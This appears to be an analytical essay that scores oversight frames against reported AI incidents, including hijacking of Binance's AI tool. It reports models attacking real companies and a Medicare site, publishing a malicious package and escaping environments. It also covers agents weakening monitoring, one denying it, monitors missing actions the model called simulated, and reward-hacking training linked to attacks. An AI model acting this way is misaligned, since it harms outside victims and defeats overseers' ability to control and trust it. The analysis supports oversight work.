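In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, held fake job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

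Both halves of the passive-tool assumption fit this case. The harm traces back to attackers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the tool pursued an aim of its own or behaved differently under test. Someone who treated the theft as another case of a rogue agent would study the tool's tendencies and might neglect the interviews. Ordinary security questions are more useful here, such as who could send the tool instructions, what it could reach, and how outsiders got that far.

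The agent frame still helps, because a security officer who treats the tool as an insider would limit its access before anyone attacked it. For example, the officer might stop it from moving money, which would make it less useful to a thief.

### The scores

Anthropic's incidents are split across three rows because they involve an open connection, the models' conduct, and a malicious package that reached other people. In the package's row, the imagined overseer works at an organisation that might install the package.

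| Risk | Supply-chain frame | Component frame | Product frame | Agent frame | Likeliest reason for the miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into a Medicare website | 0 | 1: category | 0 | 3: all but a test | Nobody read the records for weeks |
| Claude's test machines are connected to the internet | 1: owner | 4 | 4 | 4 | Nobody checked the connection |
| Claude models attack real companies | 0 | 1: category | 1: owner | 3: all but a test | No suitable test |
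| Claude's malicious package reaches other organisations | 4 | 1: category | 2: category, owner | 0 | Mostly caught: PyPI removed it within an hour |
| OpenAI's agents weaken monitoring, and one denies it | 0 | 2: category, owner | 0 | 4 | Unclear |
| Attackers hijack Binance's AI tool | 3: all but a test | 1: category | 1: category | 2: category, owner | A long and deliberate attack |

The component frame gets a point for category in every row because reliability engineers have begun to list unauthorised actions and dishonesty among the ways an AI system can fail. Under an older list, it would score lower. The product frame scores nothing for the Medicare break-in because OpenAI was using the agent internally, so there was no buyer to run an acceptance test or report a defect. The Binance row is the least certain because it depends on brief press accounts of a complicated crime.

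### The hardest cells

The open connection is the clearest case of a failure that the choice of frame doesn't explain. An engineer testing parts, a buyer inspecting a delivery and a security officer reviewing access would all have had reason to check whether the test machines could reach an outside website. Anthropic and Irregular each had the expertise to do this. Neither knew about the connection until July, which suggests that in practice no one was responsible for checking it.

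The agent frame scores only three for the models' conduct, even though Anthropic was already overseeing Claude as an agent. Anthropic's earlier reports had described recklessness and rationalisation, it had staff assigned to look for them, and it kept the transcripts. But its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

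Ordinary test runs can easily miss a problem of this kind. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so they don't measure the same tendency, but they show that conduct common in one situation can be almost absent from a large collection of others. For the same reason, the hospital's 300 clean trials would reveal very little about urgent updates.

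Building the missing test was difficult even with hindsight. Anthropic recreated the exercise as a simulation, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake, so the results can't show how often the newer models would do the same to real companies. The rates are also probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation included an automated tester that was trying to provoke misconduct.

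Monitoring has a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, reads transcripts after a run has ended. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitored model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers gave it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input doesn't always help, though. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written down the harm it was causing. Given the actions alone, the monitor flagged nothing. An overseer who uses only one version will miss something the other would find, so it makes sense to run both. Anthropic has since built monitors that can block actions during a run and found that they catch this behaviour reliably, but it built them knowing about the incidents.

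The product frame deserves more credit than its single point suggests. Anthropic ran these tests without the filters it adds to its general-release products, and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. A defender of the frame could reasonably conclude that the finished product was much safer than the model inside it. But these filters react to cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of simulated runs on ordinary programming and data tasks.

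The frame also helps to identify the decision that led to an incident. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. Adding more of them to a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 produced a model that scored 2.8 out of 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

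A court would recognise this as evidence of a safer alternative design, the kind of evidence the patient in the allergy case could not obtain. Anthropic had the training data and computers to produce it, and chose to publish the result. Even so, Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's behaviour. The decision it regrets probably made the tendency worse, but doesn't fully explain it.

The result is reversed for the malicious package. An organisation that watched only its own agents would have seen nothing unusual, since installing a package is routine. The supply-chain frame fully covers this incident, although checking signatures would have helped little because Mythos 5 really was the publisher of its package. Automatic scanning did work. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it were security companies' scanners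 looking for this kind of threat. One of those scanners leaked its credentials, so scanning also exposed a security company to the attack.

Other organisations therefore had some protection from Claude's misconduct without knowing that an AI agent was behind it. That protection covered only the route through PyPI. The first two companies Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions into their systems.

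OpenAI's weakened monitoring is hard to score under the component frame. Engineers already treat a monitor that stops working as a failure and make someone responsible for it. An alarm on a separate server would catch a complete shutdown, but it might not go off if an agent only made the monitoring less strict, so the frame gets no point for a test. The agent frame gets all four points, assuming someone compares the agent's answer with records the agent can't change.

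None of the six rows is a straightforward case of a model satisfying its grader without doing the task properly. This may reflect what gets reported more than how often it happens. A break-in has a victim and a date, while a software fix that passes its tests without solving the problem looks like an ordinary bug. Anthropic's research suggests that the two behaviors are connected, and the company suspects that training which rewards shortcuts is the main reason some models push past boundaries. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight production models attacked the platform, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flawed tests did so in 38% of runs.
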